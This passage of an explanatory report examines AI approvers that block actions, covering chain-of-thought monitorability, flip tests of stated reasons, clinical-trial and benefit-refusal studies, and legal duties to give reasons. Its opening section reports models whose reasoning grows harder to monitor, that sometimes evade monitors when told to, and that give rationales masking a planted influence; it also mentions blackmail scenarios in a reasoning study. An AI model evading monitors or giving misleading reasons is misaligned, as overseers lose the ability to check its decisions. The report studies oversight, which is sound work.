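Necessity also weakens as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. OpenAI used Guan and colleagues' tests to compare GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Averaged over the tests, a monitor did worse reading Astra's chain of thought than Sol's at most lengths of reasoning.

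Most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought, some nearly or completely empty, which left out or weakened the evidence that a monitor needs. The gap mostly closed where GPT-6 Astra wrote at greater length. It remained on two tests, one about health questions and one about destructive actions, which are a large part of what an approver has to judge. In both, a planted change shifted the model's answers while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent rationale. Turpin and colleagues described this failure in 2023.

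The UK's AI Security Institute tested how well models solve competition maths problems without any written reasoning. It estimated that GPT-6 Astra solves half of problems that are 30.9 minutes long, while GPT-5.6 Sol solves half of those that are 3.6 minutes long. The institute cautions that the GPT-6 Astra figure may be too high if some of the problems were in the model's training data. OpenAI has no current plans to let customers switch reasoning off completely, so the test does not reflect how people normally use the model.

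GPT-6 Astra is also much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling the content of its reasoning when asked. When its chains of thought were roughly 1,000 tokens long, it followed instructions about how to write them 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade monitors when told to, but saw no sign that it could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. A monitor could still find the reasoning when a task required the model to write it out.

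A model can behave better than its predecessor even if its chain of thought is harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior. Its final answers and actions were also easier to monitor, partly because the answers more often cited the planted cue on some tests. So the visible rationale may have improved in places while the chain of thought became less informative, which is another reason for an operator to store both.

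According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind has described its Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging" to monitor than past models, though its reasoning remains legible, and Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. These reports cover both short tasks and long, difficult ones. Long before 2026, a model could probably decide whether to block `git push origin --delete` without written reasoning, so monitoring an approver's written reasoning offered less protection to begin with.

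## Testing an AI approver's stated reason by changing the facts

An engineer can test an approver's stated reason by changing the facts it cites and checking whether the decision changes. If an approver says it blocked a deletion because the user's request was vague, it should allow the same deletion when the request is clear. This *flip test* doesn't rely on the model's written reasoning. It needs only the decision record and access to the same model, so it works on closed models and on approvers that write no reasoning. When researchers applied it to systems that match patients with clinical trials, the best ordinary language-model system changed its decision in only 65% of cases.

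### The procedure and its two controls

The basic test has four steps:

1. List the facts that the stated reason cites, and check that they are true of the case.
2. Write a version of the case in which those facts no longer hold and everything else stays the same.
3. Run the approver on the new version with the same model, policy and settings.
4. Record whether the verdict changed.

The first step catches some false reasons. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026), open-weight models answered a question by choosing among several candidates, each with a short profile, and said what was missing from the profile of one they rejected. About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact.

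An engineer can't tell much from a changed verdict without knowing how often the verdict changes when the facts stay the same, so the first control is to rerun the unchanged case. Setting a model's temperature (how randomly it picks each token) to zero reduces this variation but doesn't eliminate it. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often two models acting as judges changed their verdicts on identical cases. The rates were 13.3% and 13.9% at a temperature of one, and 2.8% and 7.9% at zero. A single rerun can easily miss such changes. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) recommends at least five runs for published rankings that rely on a model as judge. It also recommends reporting how many cases ever change verdict separately from how often the verdict changes in those cases.

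The second control is to change a fact that the reason doesn't cite, because any edit might change the model's output. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), models judged how persuasive images were and gave a rationale. Editing the evidence cited in the rationale moved the prediction in the expected direction 66.7% of the time, compared with 46.1% for random edits and 49.1% for irrelevant visible edits. The rate was therefore only about 20 points higher when the edit targeted the cited evidence.

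Wording alone can also affect a verdict. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy on one medical triage task fell from 96.0% to 86.6% when the cases were written in an uncertain tone, even though the clinicians' majority verdict on those cases stayed the same. The control edit should therefore change about as much text as the edit that changes a fact. *Compared to What?* (2026) revisited an earlier triage study that had found effects of gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant when those effects were compared with the effects of paraphrases that changed a similar amount of text.

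Rastogi's experiment uses both controls. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B had to choose which of two films had the director who died later. Its stated reason for rejecting *The Hole in the Wall* was that the profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence saying that the director died in 2010, the model switched to that film. The added sentence was false, but the stated reason was only that the information was missing. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length to the same profile didn't change the choice, and neither did rerunning the question without edits.

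The overall results were mixed. With three models, there were 25 cases in which only the missing fact changed the choice and 7 in which only the irrelevant sentence did. With three other models, the counts were 10 and 6, a difference that could easily be chance. Rastogi's strongest result was that the same irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when it was in the profile the model had complained about than when it was in one the model hadn't mentioned. That effect comes from where the sentence was placed, not from the stated reason, so a control edit has to go in the same place as the real one.

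Errors can also enter at the last step, when a program reads the model's answers. Rastogi's first program sometimes recorded the option that the model had just rejected. This happened in 17.1% of the responses where it could be checked, enough to change which results counted as significant. An approver that returns "allow" or "block" in a fixed field avoids this problem.

### Naming the remote branches

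To test the three grounds for the block in the running example (vagueness, irreversibility and the doubt about local branches), an engineer could run these versions, several times each:

| Version | What changes | What it suggests if the approver now allows the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | The verdict is unstable |
| B | The user writes "clean up old branches, thanks" | Trivial rewording can lift the block |
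| C | The user writes "clean up old branches on the server" | The doubt about local branches was operative |
| D | The user writes "delete the remote branches old/search-page and old/production-test" | The vagueness, the doubt about local branches, or both were operative |
| E | The second branch is called `old/checkout-test` | The word "production" was operative, although the approver never mentioned it |

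Version D is the main test. If the approver allows D but still blocks A, B and C, the missing names probably caused those blocks. Version E tests for a suspected unstated reason, so it shouldn't also serve as the neutral control.

Irreversibility is harder to test. Anthropic's approver never sees command output, so the engineer can't add a result showing that a backup exists. The engineer could instead add an earlier command that copies both branches somewhere safe. The team's policy blocks a deletion only if it is both irreversible and unrequested, so changing either fact should lead the approver to allow it. If the approver still blocks version D, it may be treating irreversibility as sufficient, which would misapply the policy.

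If the approver's quick first stage passes version D, the second stage never runs. The engineer has then tested the approver as a whole, but not the reasoning behind the original explanation. To test that reasoning, the engineer has to send both versions directly to the second stage.

A changed verdict may also be wrong. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its approver had allowed and found that, in most of them, the approver had recognised the danger but accepted something the user said as permission when it didn't cover the action. The approver's instructions treat "clean up my branches" as too little to authorise a batch deletion, and version C is not much more specific. An approver that allows C has shown that the doubt about local branches affected its verdict, but it may have accepted too little as permission.

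### Patients rejected for reasons that didn't hold up

The clinical-trial figure comes from *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a Stanford-led study published in September. It defines an accountable decision-maker as one that returns four things:

DECIDE(y, x, Π) = (d, γ, ρ, δ)

The inputs are the requirements *y*, the case *x* and the policies Π, which cover matters such as missing test results. The outputs are:

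- *d*, the decision, here eligible or ineligible
- γ, the derivation of the decision from the inputs
- ρ, the assumptions, meaning values the decision relied on that neither the case nor the policies establish
- δ, the pivotal conditions, whose change would reverse the decision

If the pivotal conditions are what the decision-maker says they are, changing them should reverse the decision. The study's measure is the share of cases in which this happens:

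PivotalFlipRate = (1 / |M<sub>δ</sub>|) × Σ 𝟙[d<sub>j</sub> ≠ d′<sub>j</sub>]

|M<sub>δ</sub>| is the number of cases tested, d<sub>j</sub> is the original decision in case *j*, and d′<sub>j</sub> is the decision after the change. The bracket equals 1 if the two decisions differ and 0 otherwise.

The study's main data set has 552 patient-trial pairs, built from 59 short synthetic patient descriptions and 479 trials. The reference answers are GPT-5's majority vote across five different sets of instructions, and a clinician checked a sample. A second set of 363 pairs has official human judgments.

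The flip test covered only rejections. One language model rewrote the patient's record so that the stated grounds for rejection no longer applied. A second model discarded rewrites that failed to remove those grounds, altered other relevant facts, created a new obstacle to approval or made no clinical sense. The original system then judged the rewritten records that remained.

| System | Valid rewrites | Changed to eligible | PivotalFlipRate |
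|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion-by-criterion prompt, GPT-4.1 | 866 | 563 | 65.0% |
| TrialGPT, an earlier published system | 599 | 366 | 61.1% |
| Criterion-by-criterion prompt, GPT-5 | 602 | 358 | 59.5% |
| LLMMatch, told to list the changes needed | 807 | 466 | 57.7% |
| LLMMatch, the researchers' single-prompt system | 464 | 227 | 48.9% |
| ZSPM, another earlier system | 417 | 111 | 26.6% |
| VERDICT, the researchers' rule-based system | 388 | 327 | 84.3% |

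Even the best ordinary system (first row) still rejected about a third of patients after the obstacle it had stated was gone. Asking LLMMatch what would have to change improved the result by only about nine points. A patient who followed such advice could go through months of treatment or further tests and still be rejected.

The exact rates are less certain than they appear in the table. The procedure included neither control, so some of the changes may be random or a reaction to the rewriting. The experiment also drew on only about 178 patient–trial pairs, so many of the 866 rewritten records must be versions of the same cases. Some rewrites were also faulty. A clinician checked a sample and accepted roughly 80% overall, but only 7 of the 15 for VERDICT. After correction for faulty rewrites, the best ordinary system scores 72.7% (95% interval 65% to 82%) and VERDICT 80.9% (56% to 95%).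 These ranges overlap, so VERDICT's lead on this measure is uncertain. The ordinary systems' failures are still too common to blame on bad rewrites.

### When the verdict doesn't change

Suppose an operator tests 200 blocked actions and gets these results:

| What changed | Verdicts that flipped | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cited fact | 130 | 65% | 58% to 71% |
| Nothing | 10 | 5% | 3% to 9% |
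| An uncited fact | 10 | 5% | 3% to 9% |

The intervals use Wilson's formula, as the VERDICT study does for its raw rates:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 130 flips in 200 trials (65%), the 95% Wilson interval is 58.2% to 71.3%. About 10 of those flips would probably have followed any edit of that size, which leaves roughly 120 that depend on the cited facts. Subtracting both controls would count random variation twice, because it already affects the runs in which an uncited fact changed.

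For the 70 verdicts that stayed the same, the operator should first check that the edits changed the facts they were meant to change. In the clinical-trial study, the clinician looked at ten rewritten records that had not changed the best ordinary system's decision and found that three still contained the cited obstacle.

If the edit was sound, the result has two main explanations. The stated reason may not have affected the decision, so removing it made no difference. Or it may have been a real reason, but another independent reason was enough to produce the block by itself. The second explanation may partly account for ZSPM's very low score. The researchers removed only the obstacles that the patient's record clearly showed, and left criteria that the record didn't address. ZSPM often marks such criteria as "not met", so it may have kept rejecting patients because of missing information.

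Cases with a single ground help to tell the readings apart. The operator sorts the 200 blocks by the grounds that the policy actually provides in each case, since the approver may have left some out. Suppose the result is:

| Grounds for the block under the policy | Cases | Flipped | Still blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the one the approver cited | 120 | 96 | 24 |
| At least one other that it didn't cite | 80 | 34 | 46 |

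In the first row, the edit removed the only legitimate ground for blocking, so the approver should have allowed all 120 actions. It still blocked 24, so in those cases something outside the policy, perhaps a word in a branch's name, was enough to produce the verdict. The stated reason might also have been enough by itself, but a user who fixes the stated problem will still be blocked. This 20% rate, with an interval of about 14% to 28%, is a better measure of misleading reasons than the overall 35%.

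The 46 cases in the second row don't yet show whether the cited ground affected the decision. The operator can turn each into a single-ground case by removing the uncited ground and checking that the approver still blocks the action. Removing the cited ground as well then shows whether it made a difference. For example, if a command would both delete shared work and send data outside the company, and the approver cited only the deletion, the operator would first change the destination to an internal server. If the approver still blocked the command, the operator would then remove the deletion and check again.

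### What a changed verdict leaves open

If changing the cited fact flips the verdict, that fact made a difference in this case. The approver may still have settled on the verdict first and then written a correct explanation for it. The order hardly matters to someone deciding what to change before trying again.

Omissions are a more serious problem, because no finite set of edits can rule out every unstated factor. Suppose the approver blocks a deletion only when both the request is vague and a branch name contains "production", but its explanation mentions only the vagueness. Making the request clear lifts the block, so the explanation passes the test. Renaming the branch would expose the omission, but only an engineer who already suspected the name mattered would try that.

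The altered case may also be unrealistic, because changing one fact can leave it inconsistent with others. If a patient's cancer is changed from stage III to stage IV but the scans and treatment stay the same, the result is a record that no real patient would have. The model might then be responding to the inconsistency. Rastogi found that the added facts and the irrelevant sentences did not read equally naturally. In the third of cases where they were closest in naturalness, the clearest effect of a stated reason was weaker and no longer statistically significant.

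Unnatural edits can hide an influence as well. *Thought Branches* (2025) changed sentences in models' chains of thought in scenarios where the model could resort to blackmail. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other models had little effect, and the models often ignored or quickly overwrote them. Replacements that the model itself generated at that point in its reasoning had much larger effects. The paper edited the reasoning, not the facts of a case, but an approver could similarly ignore a clumsy sentence in a user's message.

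One option is to have the approver write the altered case. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models by having them classify a text and then edit it as little as possible to change their own classification. Larger models did this better, by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. When the models had to name their key evidence before editing, their edits matched human judgments of relevance more closely but changed the classification no more reliably, and often less. Reviewers who choose edits because they look sensible could likewise pick ones that don't change the approver's decision. It seems safer to have someone who knows the field write the edits and a second person who hasn't seen the results reject the implausible ones.

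### Deriving the decision and the reason from rules

VERDICT uses a solver, rather than the language model, to make the decision. A solver is a program that works out whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all hold at once. The model first translates the trial's criteria into separate conditions and the logic that connects them. It then searches the patient's record for the facts those conditions need, and marks each fact as observed, filled in by a policy on missing data, or unresolved.

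Suppose a trial requires patients to be at least 18, to have stage IV cancer and not to have kidney failure. The patient is 60 and has stage III cancer, and the record doesn't mention the kidneys. The policy treats an unreported disease as absent. The solver finds that these facts can't satisfy the trial's conditions, so the patient is ineligible. It then keeps the conditions fixed and looks for the smallest change to the patient's facts that would satisfy them. Here that change is from stage III to stage IV, so the solver reports cancer stage as the pivotal condition. If the patient were 16, it would report both age and stage. A language model then puts the result into ordinary prose.

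This limits the reasons that can affect a decision. In one of the study's examples, LLMMatch rejected a ten-year-old boy with symptoms of sleep apnoea because the trial didn't explicitly include children. None of the criteria the systems listed for that trial includes a minimum age. A solver can't reject a patient for failing a condition that isn't in the criteria, and VERDICT found the boy eligible, which matches the reference answer.

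Within the translated version of a case, the stated reason always matches the decision. Changing the pivotal conditions always reverses the decision, so the PivotalFlipRate is exactly 1. The 84.3% in the table is lower because that test rewrote the patient's record in ordinary language and then had a model translate it again. The solver also applies a policy the same way every time. Ordinary systems reached the decision that the missing-data policy required in only 71% to 81% of cases, even when the researchers had already applied the policy to each criterion. VERDICT didn't lose accuracy on the main data set, where it was right 90.2% of the time with GPT-4.1, compared with 87.9% for LLMMatch.

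The guarantee doesn't cover the translation. In an audit of 348 criteria, another language model judged 94.3% fully correct. The errors included mishandled negatives and omitted conditions. For some trials, the translation dropped part of a range, so that "aged 18 to 65" became "at least 18". Translation errors changed 10 of 363 final decisions in the second data set, including one where "or" was read as "and". In such a case, the solver derives the wrong answer without making a logical error. The guarantee also doesn't cover the prose at the end, because a language model writes it.

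VERDICT disagreed with the official answers in that data set 59 times, and 31 of those disagreements came from how it filled gaps in the record, more than came from translation. The VERDICT study treats the choice of policy for missing information as a value judgment, because a strict policy would shut out patients whose records are thin, often for reasons such as insurance or language. It also warns that a formal derivation can look so authoritative that reviewers check the extracted facts less carefully. Those facts need careful checking, because most of the remaining errors are in them.

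With a rule for branch deletion, the model would answer only the factual questions, such as whether the user asked for the deletion. The word "production" could still sway those answers, so an engineer would run the flip test on them as well as on the verdict. Rules like this suit entry criteria, income limits and many kinds of command. They would help much less in deciding whether a post is harassment, because nearly all the difficulty there is in the factual questions.

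### Fixing the evidence before the verdict

Even when nobody can write the rules as logic, an operator can make the approver commit to its evidence before it decides. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested this with five small open-weight models that judged which of two summaries of a document was better. In most of the experiments, the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so they were about equally good. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

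The researchers kept the summaries fixed and changed only the labels, which attributed each summary to a language model or an older kind of program. The labels could be absent, "true", swapped or replaced by meaningless badges. One model had written both summaries in each pair, so the "true" labels were just the ones assigned to that pair. This resembles the second control of the flip test, because a label is not evidence about a summary's quality. Without labels, a judge based on Gemma-2-9B chose the first summary 540 times in 1,000. With the "true" labels, which credited that summary to a language model, the judge chose it all 1,000 times.

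Tapwal and colleagues compared three ways of judging. The baseline gave a verdict and a short explanation. The second approach told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. The third made it write notes on each of those criteria with supporting quotations, locked the notes, and then had it score the summaries from the notes alone. In one test, the judges first saw swapped labels and then learned the "true" ones:

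| Way of judging | Verdicts revised after the labels changed |
|---|---|
| Verdict with a short explanation | 76% to 85% |
| Criteria considered first | 76% to 82% |
| Evidence locked first | 5% to 22% |

Having the judges consider the criteria first made almost no difference. An operator who adds "consider the following factors" to an approver's instructions may therefore get tidier explanations without removing the hidden influences. The labels could also change the explanation without changing the verdict. When swapping the labels didn't change Mistral-7B's verdict, about 43% of its explanations still leaned towards the label's description, though for three of the other judges the figure was 10% or less.

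The advantage of locked evidence is probably smaller than it appears from these numbers. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals, and some of their results are hard to explain. For instance, the baseline Mistral judge chose the same summary in all 1,000 trials with "true" labels and all 1,000 with swapped labels, so it doesn't seem to have been following the labels. More importantly, judges with locked evidence called a tie in 82% to 94% of unlabelled comparisons, while the baseline judges never did, although their instructions allowed it. A tie was usually the correct verdict here, but so many ties left little for a label to change. An approver has to allow or block an action and can't call a tie, so an operator who adopts locked evidence would need to rerun the flip test to find out whether it helps.

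## Giving the affected person a reason they can act on

People who receive a refusal usually want to know what they could change to get a different answer, and a true reason isn't always enough for that. A refusal may have several reasons, each sufficient on its own. Someone who learns only one can fix that problem, apply again and be refused again. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, measured how often language models give such incomplete explanations, and found that checking whether the stated reasons are correct doesn't catch them.

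### The family with too many assets and a home

One of the study's test cases is a family applying for public housing in the United States. Federal rules bar families with net assets over $100,000, and separately bar families that own a home suitable for them to live in. Both rules exclude this family. A program applied the rules and refused the application. The language model Gemma-4-12B then explained that the family's assets exceeded the limit, cited the correct regulation and added that this ruled out admission "regardless of other qualifying factors".

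The explanation is true, but a family that acted on it would bring its assets under the limit, reapply and be refused again because of the home. A family that knew both reasons could plan to deal with them together, since selling the home, for example, might push its assets back over the limit.

### When one reason is enough

Recourse is something the affected person can change to get a different decision. Arunkumar V calls an explanation *recourse-valid* if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision while everything else, including the person's request, stays the same. A student could avoid a refusal by applying for a different kind of aid, but that wouldn't get them the grant they wanted.

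In symbols, let D be the decision rule, x the facts of the case and Δ the cited facts that the person may change. Then:

RV = 1 if some case y differs from x only in Δ and D(y) = allow; otherwise RV = 0

Suppose the team in the running example has three rules about branches on the shared server:

- Rule 1: block a deletion if there is no backup and the user hasn't named the branches.
- Rule 2: block a deletion outside working hours if the user hasn't named the branches.
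- Rule 3: block every deletion during a release freeze, a period before a new version comes out when nobody may change the server.

In the study, a reason is a smallest set of facts that guarantees the refusal. Rule 1 therefore supplies one reason made of two facts, and changing either fact defeats it. Now suppose the explanation cites only the two facts in Rule 1:

| Rules that apply | Reasons for the block | Recourse-valid? |
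|---|---|---|
| 1 | {no backup, no names} | Yes. A backup or the names would lift the block |
| 1 and 2 | {no backup, no names}, {out of hours, no names} | Yes. Naming the branches defeats both reasons |
| 1 and 3 | {no backup, no names}, {release freeze} | No. The freeze still blocks the deletion |

The general principle is that an explanation is recourse-valid exactly when it cites at least one changeable fact from every reason. The proof has two short parts:

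1. Suppose the explanation cites nothing from one of the reasons. Whatever the person does about the cited facts, the facts in that reason stay as they were. They are enough for a refusal by themselves, so the refusal stands.
2. Suppose instead that no change to the cited facts would help. Then the remaining facts guarantee the refusal. They must contain a smallest set that does so, and that set is a reason from which the explanation cites nothing.

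An explanation that gives a single reason therefore works only if that reason shares a changeable fact with every other reason. Arunkumar V claims no new theory, since logicians already knew the underlying result. But the result lets an operator find the problem in the policy before any model writes anything.

Recourse validity is a lenient standard. When Rules 1 and 2 apply, a user might read that there is no backup and no names, make a backup, and find the deletion still blocked. The explanation still counts as valid because the other change would have worked.

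### Twenty models explain refusals

The study covers seven rule systems: two sets of permissions for shared documents and code, two checks on software before it runs, and US eligibility rules for food assistance, public housing and student aid. A program makes every decision, so the true reasons are known exactly. Twenty language models wrote 141,750 explanations of up to 420 refusals, half of which had several reasons. In the standard version, the model was given the case, the decision and the rules, and had to write two to four sentences for an audit log. Another model listed the facts cited in each explanation. Arunkumar V also labelled 200 explanations by hand, and the verdicts on recourse based on those labels matched the verdicts based on the model's labels 95% of the time.

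In six of the seven systems, no single reason would have given the person recourse in 95% to 100% of refusals with at least two reasons. In the seventh, all the reasons shared a fact about the user's role, and any one of them would have given recourse, as the principle predicts.

Under the benefit rules, several reasons for refusal often applied at once. For food assistance, more than one reason applied in 2,176 of the 3,108 combinations of facts that led to a refusal. These combinations are possible cases, so the count doesn't show how often real families face more than one obstacle.

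#### Asking whether the advice would work

The study scored each check by how well it separated explanations that gave recourse from those that didn't, on the same scale as the probes of models' activations, where 0.5 is guessing. These are the scores for refusals with several reasons:

| Check | Score |
|---|---|
| Does the explanation give a reason that really applied? | 0.49 |
| What share of the cited facts belong to some reason? | 0.48 |
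| AI judges: are the stated reasons correct? | 0.56 to 0.62 |
| GPT-6 Luna as judge: would acting on this explanation work? | 0.97 |
| Gemma-4-31B as judge, same question | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B as judge, same question | 0.67 |

On refusals with only one reason, the first check scored 0.93 for the smaller models. It fails on refusals with more than one reason because useless explanations can also give a true reason. Of 17,859 explanations that gave at least one complete and true reason, 37% would still have left the person refused. The AI judges were no stricter, and gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness.

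An operator who already uses a model to review explanations could therefore improve the review a great deal by asking it a different question. But the model has to be strong enough, and the only way to find out is to test it on cases with known answers.

#### Stronger models and more reasons

With the standard prompt, the five frontier models (three Claude and two GPT-6 models) gave recourse in 92% to 99% of refusals that had several reasons. Open-weight models with 27 to 32 billion parameters did so in 44% to 97%, and those with 8 to 21 billion in 23% to 70%. Four open-weight models gave recourse in 40% to 77% of these refusals without reasoning first, and in 89% to 99% when they reasoned before answering.

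All groups did worse as the number of reasons grew. The table shows the average share of recourse-valid explanations:

| Reasons for the refusal | Smaller open models | Same models, told to name every rule | Open models with reasoning | Frontier models | Facts to change, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% | 2.9 |
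| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% | 4.5 |

A frontier model is therefore fairly dependable when two or three rules block an applicant. The last row comes from only 34 cases, but it suggests that applicants blocked by the most rules get the least reliable explanations. In those cases, extra reasoning effort raised Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 76% to 93%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 only from 76% to 78%.

#### Getting a model to give every reason

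The simplest fix was to add one sentence telling the model to name every rule or missing permission behind the refusal. Scores rose by 14 to 61 percentage points for all 14 open-weight models that had started below 90%. The frontier models gained at most 5 points because they had little room to improve. The added sentence also made the explanations longer and usually less precise, which matters because an explanation that cited every fact in the file would always be recourse-valid, but nobody could use it.

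A more obvious instruction, to tell the person exactly what would need to change, made little difference in three of the smaller models, moving the share of recourse-valid explanations by between −6 and +2 points. Most explanations written under this instruction suggested a usable change, but making exactly that change got the request allowed in only 17% to 21% of cases. A model can easily turn one reason into confident advice without checking whether anything else would block the request.

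The most reliable method was to work out the reasons from the rules and then have the model put them into words. Three smaller models that received the full list of reasons gave recourse 95% of the time on average. An operator with written rules can work out the reasons with ordinary code or a solver, as VERDICT does for clinical trials.

Sometimes an applicant can't change the facts behind a refusal. A person can't change their age, and some convictions permanently bar a family from public housing. Among the possible cases refused for several reasons, facts like these left no realistic way to reverse 45% of the food-assistance refusals and 86% of the housing refusals. These applicants need to know that nothing they change will alter the outcome, and how to dispute the facts if they are wrong. The study didn't measure whether models tell people this. It also didn't test the explanations on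 human readers, so it shows which explanations could work, but not what people would do with them.

### What a notice must contain by law

The four laws most relevant to notices from an AI approver differ in how closely the stated reason must match the factor that produced the decision.

| Duty | Decisions covered | Must the person ask? | Must the reason be the operative one? | Status in December 2026 |
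|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B (US) | Refused credit and similar decisions | Sometimes | Very nearly | In force |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Fully automated decisions with serious effects | Yes | In part | In force since 2018; leading judgment from 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | Decisions based on listed high-risk AI systems | Yes | Not expressly | Start date has passed, but its practical effect is unclear |
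| Digital Services Act, Article 17 (EU) | Removed posts, suspended accounts and similar restrictions | No | Largely | In force since 2024 |

None of them is likely to cover the blocked deletion, so a programmer's right to a reason depends on the operator's own policy.

#### Credit in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, published by Consumer Compliance Outlook, quotes legislative history from 1976 that gives examples of reasons applicants should learn, such as a recent move to the area or a recent change of job. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which issues the detailed rules, wrote in 2024 that notices explaining refusals help people improve their credit status and correct lenders' mistakes. The CFPB says they also help prevent and identify discrimination.

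Regulation B requires lenders to give the specific, principal reasons for an adverse decision. The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) quotes the regulation to show that a lender can't simply tell applicants they failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, is stricter about truthfulness than the other three laws. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. If the age of an applicant's car lowered the score, the lender has to disclose that, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. If a lender scores an application and then has a loan officer review it, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed.

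A lender would break this rule if its model refused people because of one factor and the lender gave them a respectable explanation based on another. The rule is stricter than what American courts usually require of a public agency. It still leaves a small gap, because a factor can be "considered" without affecting the outcome.

The commentary is much weaker on recourse. A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that it was too short. The commentary also advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. Arunkumar V points out that a lender could follow this advice and still leave an applicant without recourse if more than four independent reasons applied.

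One accepted way to choose the reasons is to list the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. Suppose an applicant has 80 points and needs 100, and the factor with the largest shortfall could add at most 15. The notice would correctly name that factor, but fixing it would raise the score only to 95.

#### The refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, known in court as CK, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain personal data "equal weighting". The information she received suggested that her credit was very good, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

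The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people in CK's position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Producing a credit score can count as such a decision, as the EU's highest court held in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court ruled that people can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A complex formula isn't enough, and neither is a description of every step, because most people couldn't understand either. If the result reported to CK differed from the one used to refuse her, the company would have to explain how it reached the one it used.

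The word "actually" rules out an invented account of how the system works, but an accurate account of the procedure may still not identify the fact that decided one person's case. The judgment is closer to recourse than to a strict requirement to give the operative reason. It mainly protects people's ability to contest a decision, and it suggests that a national court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result.

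#### Two newer European duties

Article 86 of the AI Act covers both automated decisions and decisions that people make with an AI system's help. The affected person can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The Article doesn't expressly require those elements to be the factors that produced the system's output. An official who adopted an AI recommendation could perhaps satisfy the Article with a sound justification unrelated to why the AI made it. The Article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

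It is unclear whether anyone can use the right in Article 86 before December 2027. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that this year's amendments kept the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, which covers Article 86. But the rules that classify the listed systems as high-risk are among those postponed to December 2027, a date also given in FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The amended Act also largely exempts systems already in use by the later date, unless their design changes significantly. A person refused a loan in 2028 by an unchanged system from 2026 may therefore have no right under Article 86, though the GDPR might still help. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

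The Digital Services Act, as enacted in 2022, requires online platforms and other hosting services to give users a statement of reasons when they restrict content or accounts for being illegal or breaking the service's terms. Under Article 17, the statement must include the facts the service relied on, the rule it applied, any use of automation and the ways to appeal. Requiring the facts relied on suggests that the statement should give the reason that actually led to the decision. But the duty covers only restrictions, so someone harmed by a post gets no such statement when an approver leaves it up.

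### Whether explanations serve the person at all

Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, doubt that a legal right to an AI explanation does much good. They identify four purposes for which the law requires reasons:

- to make the decision better and fairer
- to let people challenge it
- to respect the people involved as autonomous agents
- to strengthen the decision-maker's authority

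Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that explanations of AI decisions serve three of the purposes of giving reasons poorly or not at all. Having to justify a decision makes an official slow down and worry about colleagues, reputation and review, but it has no such effect on software. Many explanation techniques only approximate what a model did, and produce charts that most people can't read. The operator and the applicant also often want different outcomes, which gives the operator a motive to be vague. The paper also questions whether a machine can show respect by acknowledging a person's agency.

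The fourth purpose worries them most because AI explanations serve it well. A fluent explanation can lead people to accept a wrong decision. They cite research in which people complied more readily with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification.

Some of this applies less to current approvers. A model that reasons before its verdict may be influenced by its own writing, though the experiments show that an operator can't assume so. Notices can also put pressure on the people who run the system. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues accept that this might happen but expect little effect. Their doubts about approximate explanations don't apply when the decision follows written rules, because a program can then calculate every reason exactly.

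The danger of persuasion is harder to dismiss. The housing explanation cited a regulation and sounded final, which could easily discourage a family from asking whether there were other obstacles. That seems a good argument against sending people untested explanations, but a weaker one against explaining decisions at all, because a family that receives no reason has even less to act on. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues say that a key limitation of their case is that it offers no alternative.

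### Whether full reasons help people cheat

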